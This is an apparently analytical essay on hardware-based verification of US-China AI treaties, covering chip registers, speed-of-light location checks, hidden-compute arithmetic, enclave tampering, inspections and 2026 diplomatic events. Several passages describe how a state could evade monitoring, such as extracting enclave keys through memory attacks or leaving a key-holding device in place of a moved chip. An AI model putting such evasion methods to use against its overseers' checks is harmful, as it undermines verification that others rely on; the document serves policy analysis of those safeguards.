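Growth in the number of chips weakens the case for waiting for better hardware. At Emberson's rate, global AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months, so after a two-year development project there would be about 11 times as much capacity to monitor. The number of chips would grow more slowly because each new chip is faster, but installers would still face a much bigger job. This growth may not last, and a treaty might itself slow it down.

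Fast growth also helps new designs spread quickly, along with any flaws in them. When capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of it is less than a year old (1 − 1/3.3 ≈ 0.7). If every new chip had built-in verification from a certain day, those chips would provide about 70% of the world's capacity after one year and 91% after two.

The older chips, equivalent to 16 million H100s, would still be just as powerful when they made up only 9% of the total, and the secret training run in the example needs only 5,000 chips. To enforce a ban on undeclared large runs, states would have to monitor the old chips in some other way, buy them back, or wait for them to wear out. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an NVIDIA AI chip at three to six years, so buying the old chips back after a few years should cost much less than replacing them today. But if the treaty also limited purchases of new chips, owners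 would have good reason to keep the old ones running longer.

Ansari also objects to waiting. Governments can put verification features into AI chips relatively easily while only a few companies can make the chips, and he argues that this period is ending. NVIDIA designs most of the accelerators in use and TSMC makes most of the leading ones, so a new requirement would reach much of the market through two companies. But AMD, Google, Amazon, Intel and Huawei have rival designs, and Chinese manufacturers are trying to catch up with TSMC. Ansari thinks built-in mechanisms would take about as long to develop and spread as the time left. Work that starts late could therefore produce a good design that important manufacturers don't need to adopt.

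The argument is plausible, but the deadline is unknown. Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how long Chinese manufacturers will need. The requirement could also bring the deadline forward, because China would have another reason to make its own chips if it didn't trust the monitoring in foreign ones. A treaty with China would probably have to include Chinese chipmakers from the start, however concentrated the rest of the industry was.

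Retrofits depend less on this window. A network tap or interlock can treat the accelerator as a closed box, so engineers could adapt it to a Huawei chip without redesigning the chip. That matters for states that can't buy NVIDIA's newest products. But the Verifier still has to know where the chips are, which becomes harder as more factories make them.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres later. They judge that governments could set up a register of chip owners and locations in less than a year, with no major technical obstacles. A register doesn't show what the chips are doing, and a state could leave some out. But it is cheap, and delaying it does lasting damage, because inspectors can fit a tap to an old server in 2030 only if they know the server exists.

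## Which agreements need which level of security?

Two rivals could probably test a single model together on commercial enclaves in a guarded room, but they couldn't rely on them to verify a strict ban on large training runs. The two cases differ in what a cheating party would gain, how many machines it would have to tamper with, and for how long.

| Agreement | What a cheat gains | Cost of one undetected breach | Hardware that could be adequate |
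|---|---|---|---|
| Joint evaluation of one model | The Verifier's test questions, or the Prover's weights | New questions, or the permanent loss of a model | Commercial enclaves on a few guarded machines |
| Reporting of chip locations | Chips for undeclared work | One missing chip or server | Attestation on existing chips, plus inspections |
| Cap on training compute per model | A larger model than the rules allow | Often a small overshoot | Counters or enclaves at home; enclosed meters between rivals |
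| Ban on large training runs between rivals | A model that the other side has given up | Possibly the whole point of the agreement | Taps or guarantee processors, plus inspectors and guards |

Ansari sorts the options by the number of parties instead. He matches enclave attestation with domestic regulation and voluntary commitments, and location tracking and remote attestation with agreements between two states. He assigns on-chip meters, flexHEGs and inspections to multilateral treaties. His choice makes sense for domestic regulation, because a regulator can take a company to court. But a ban agreed only by the United States and China would face attackers as capable as any under a larger treaty, so it would need the meters too.

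### One model, tested once

A joint evaluation needs only a few servers for a few days. The Verifier can replace leaked test questions, but the Prover can't recover stolen weights. The states should therefore design the evaluation mainly to protect the weights, for instance by running it in the Prover's building on machines with no outside connection.

Ansari cites research by Nevo and colleagues suggesting that the size of frontier models, which can reach terabytes, makes unauthorised copying somewhat easier to detect. This helps only if the thief's connection is slow, because a terabyte takes just 80 seconds to transfer at 100 gigabits a second.

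Both sides could also take precautions that would be impossible across a whole data centre. Eight GPUs at $30,000 each cost $240,000, so the states could buy a server for a single test, watch it throughout and destroy it afterwards. The enclave would then be one of several protections. Ansari considers enclaves better suited to limited tasks like this than to full frontier training runs.

### Where the chips are

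Location reporting can use hardware that already exists. A server in a known place sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server times the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, a chip that answers after t seconds can be no further away than

d = c × t / 2,

where c is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. They think the enclave on NVIDIA's H100 could sign the replies.

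Relaying the messages through another computer only adds delay, so it can't make a chip seem nearer than it is. The Prover could do that with a stolen key, by leaving a cheap device that holds the key in the declared building and moving the chip elsewhere. But each stolen key hides only one chip or server, and an inspector who asks to see the machine would find it gone. Commercial security may therefore be enough if the aim is to keep track of most chips.

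It matters more if the states use the location reports to enforce something else. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, IFP forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get about 7% of its advanced computing power from smuggled chips and nearly a third from rented data centres abroad. Location checks could expose smuggled chips that still respond to them. The rented chips would be where their owners said they were, and the checks wouldn't show who was using them.

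### How much can a Prover hide?

For the cap and the ban, the required precision depends on the threshold. If a data centre has N chips that each perform r operations a second, and the Prover hides a share h of their work, the hidden work reaches a threshold of T operations after

t = T / (h × N × r).

If 1% of Gloria Z's 10,000 chips are hidden and each runs 10¹⁵ operations a second, they reach 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. She rounds this to 100 days and calls the estimate very rough. The table varies the hidden share and the threshold.

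| Hidden share | Equivalent chips | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 years | 32 years | 317 years |
| 1% | 100 | 116 days | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 5% | 500 | 23 days | 231 days | 6.3 years |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 days | 116 days | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 days | 23 days | 231 days |

A 1% accounting error is harmless if the threshold is 10²⁶ operations but decisive if it is 10²⁴. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Training BLOOM, an open model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, a total that the computation hidden by a 1% error would reach in 67 days.

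These times assume the chips run at full speed. If hidden training ran at only 40% of that speed, 116 days would become 289, but the general pattern would be the same.

The share also becomes misleading as fleets grow, because the number of chips a cheat needs doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. Reaching 10²⁴ operations in a year takes about 32 chips at the speed of Gloria Z's, 10²⁵ takes about 317, and 10²⁶ about 3,170. In her data centre, 32 chips are 0.3% of the total. In a country with a million chips, they are 0.003%, which a power meter is unlikely to detect.

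A large hidden run could also use chips spread across many buildings, if the chips can work together over slow connections. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. In one of these projects, INTELLECT-1, the machines synchronised only once every 38 minutes. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with frontier training. If they can, a network tap would have much less traffic to catch.

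A cap can tolerate more unrecorded work than a ban. Suppose the states allow up to 10²⁶ operations per model, and the Prover uses Gloria Z's whole data centre for a declared run of 116 days. If 1% of the work goes unrecorded, the model ends up with about 1% more operations than the cap allows. The states can allow for that with a safety margin. A separate hidden model of 10²⁴ operations wouldn't break the rule.

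Caps have a different weakness, because people can argue about what counts toward them. Ansari describes a developer that trains a large "teacher" model above a threshold, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model that stays below. A treaty would forbid the teacher if it capped every training run, but not if it covered only released models. The states also have to decide whether to count fine-tuning an existing model, which usually takes less than 1% of the original compute. Better hardware can't settle these questions, and the states have to answer them before a meter can count anything.

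Equipment that is accurate enough when the states sign may not stay accurate enough, either. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a ban on that ability needs a lower threshold. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to fall to 10²⁴ in a little over three years, and the number of hidden chips that the Verifier could overlook for a year would fall from about 317 to 32.

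### Who is likely to attack?

Ansari argues that it makes little sense to call a device tamper-proof without saying who the attacker is. A company that wants to avoid fees or reports will mostly attack through software, for instance by changing firmware or making one type of work look like another. Signed firmware and secure boot can stop much of this. A well-funded group outside government could also use equipment that anyone can buy to disturb a chip's voltage, or to work out keys from its power use or electromagnetic emissions. For both attackers, he wants cheating to cost more than complying.

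A government can also cut and rewire a chip's circuits or probe them under a microscope. Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips, so he worries more about a backdoor that affects a whole production run. Against states, he asks only for tamper evidence.

His argument about scale holds for attacks that require surgery on individual chips, but the memory attacks of 2025 are much faster. At the reported 15 minutes per server, a Prover could extract the keys from four eight-GPU servers in an hour. Those servers hold 32 chips, enough to perform 10²⁴ operations in a year. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 400 servers and 100 hours of work, which a government could easily manage.

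A strict threshold makes cheating easier to carry out and harder to find, and the effect on detection is larger. If inspectors opened 300 of the 1,250 servers in Gloria Z's data centre and could recognise the tampering, they would almost certainly find at least one of the 400 altered servers. If only four were altered, their chance would be about 67%. If those four were among the 125,000 servers of a country with a million chips, opening 300 would give inspectors about a 1% chance.

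### When evidence comes too late

The International Atomic Energy Agency, Ansari's model for treaties, keeps accounts of nuclear material and combines them with inspections, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. For AI, a chip register would replace the material accounts, and power monitoring would replace environmental sampling. A Prover that broke into its own chips would risk leaving a mismatch in one of these records.

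He also lists where the comparison fails. Detectors at a border can pick up nuclear material because it is radioactive, but AI chips give off nothing distinctive. The nuclear system took decades to build and still has gaps. Model weights can also be copied, so nobody can confirm that a state has deleted the last copy of a model. By contrast, if a state diverts plutonium, inspectors may discover the loss while the material is still in a warehouse, and the state might be made to return it.

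This objection is decisive when the threat is theft of model weights. The Prover needs safeguards that prevent the theft, such as isolation and strict limits on what can leave the room.

For secret training the objection is weaker, because the model doesn't exist until the run is finished. Tamper evidence is useful if

inspection interval + time to settle the dispute < time to reach the threshold.

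Suppose inspectors check every server every 60 days and the states need another 30 days to decide whether a broken seal was an accident. They could then stop Gloria Z's hidden run by day 90, which is 26 days before it would finish. If the Prover hid 5% of the work instead, the run would finish on day 23, before the first inspection. Tamper-responsive equipment would have a clear advantage in that case because it raises the alarm immediately.

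Discovering a violation after the training run has finished still has some value. The Verifier's government would know it no longer had any reason to hold back, and fear of that might deter cheating that depends on secrecy. But the cheating side would have a head start, and an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing would already have failed.

### Enclaves and guards first, modules later

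States could start with what they have and improve it. First, they would register their chips, turn on commercial enclaves and rely on cameras, guards and inspectors to deter physical attacks. They would add hardened modules once engineers had built and tested them. Ansari proposes a similar sequence for institutions, with domestic rules first, then agreements between two states, then a multilateral treaty. He points out that nuclear arms control developed in this order.

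The main argument for stages is that the states could reach an agreement sooner. Modules may take two to five years, and Ansari warns that waiting for an ideal treaty would leave a dangerous gap while AI is improving fastest. He wants governments to start coordinating now on chip registers, identity checks for large cloud customers and hardware security specifications, since later agreements will need them.

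The other benefit is experience. Two governments that ran even a weak system for a year would learn how often equipment fails without tampering and how long disputes take to settle, and they would have trained inspectors. No laboratory can supply this information, and a later, stricter treaty would depend on it.

However, weak equipment may give leaders a false sense of security, which Ansari worries would delay better alternatives. He advises governments not to pass rules that depend on hardware nobody has developed. Gloria Z says that cameras and locked cages deter physical attacks in ordinary data centres, but considers key theft through the memory connection "relatively low-hanging fruit" for a state under a treaty. A government that trusted the enclaves' reports might stop its own research while its rival carried on.

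Temporary equipment also tends to stay in use. Once companies have paid for it and inspectors know how to use it, few people will want to replace it. A state that had found a way to bypass it would have the strongest reason to resist an upgrade, and could easily claim that its objection was cost.

The negotiators could reduce both dangers by writing an expiry date into the agreement, after which enclave reports no longer count as sufficient evidence. They could also match each stage's limit to what the equipment can measure. In Gloria Z's data centre, nearly a third of a year's work could be hidden before the hidden work exceeded a limit of 10²⁶ operations. That share falls to about 3% for a limit of 10²⁵ and about 0.3% for 10²⁴. The states could begin with the loosest limit and lower it as their measurements improved. Until then, more powerful models would be legal, which may defeat the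 purpose if those are the models the states fear.

### How much time might negotiators have?

Events in autumn 2026 suggest that political leaders could ask for an agreement long before the hardware is ready. China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The passages from the two statements in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention an exchange of views on risks and benefits, but not verification.

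An incident channel needs no access to the other side's chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations between the countries allow.

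On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a slightly wider agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Of the four agreements, a joint evaluation is the closest to this and the best suited to existing enclaves, though letting a rival test your model goes much further than sharing advice on how to test.

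In September, Donald Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails. On 20 November, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he announced that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details about what these would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Bessent said the same day that the two leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance. None of the proposed hardware would be much use here, since a record of a chip's calculations can't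 show whether an officer really considered the machine's advice.

The next round of the AI dialogue was set for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN. It is unclear whether that round dealt with verification. At the start of December, Trump and Xi were days away from their fourth meeting of the year, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

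Frequent summits don't guarantee a quick treaty. The two militaries were still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents, which had progressed slowly even though it needed no new technology. But Trump went from being reluctant to supporting joint guardrails in two months. If those guardrails became limits on training in 2027, the negotiators would have to make do with installed chips, registers, inspectors and whatever taps engineers had ready.

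Even the installed chips may be less useful for verification than they seem. On 16 November the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including rented ones abroad. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the NVIDIA H200s they could still buy, because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. If China moves more of its AI work to Chinese chips, NVIDIA's enclaves will cover less of it. Negotiators would then need to examine the Chinese chips' own security features or use external devices that work with any chip.
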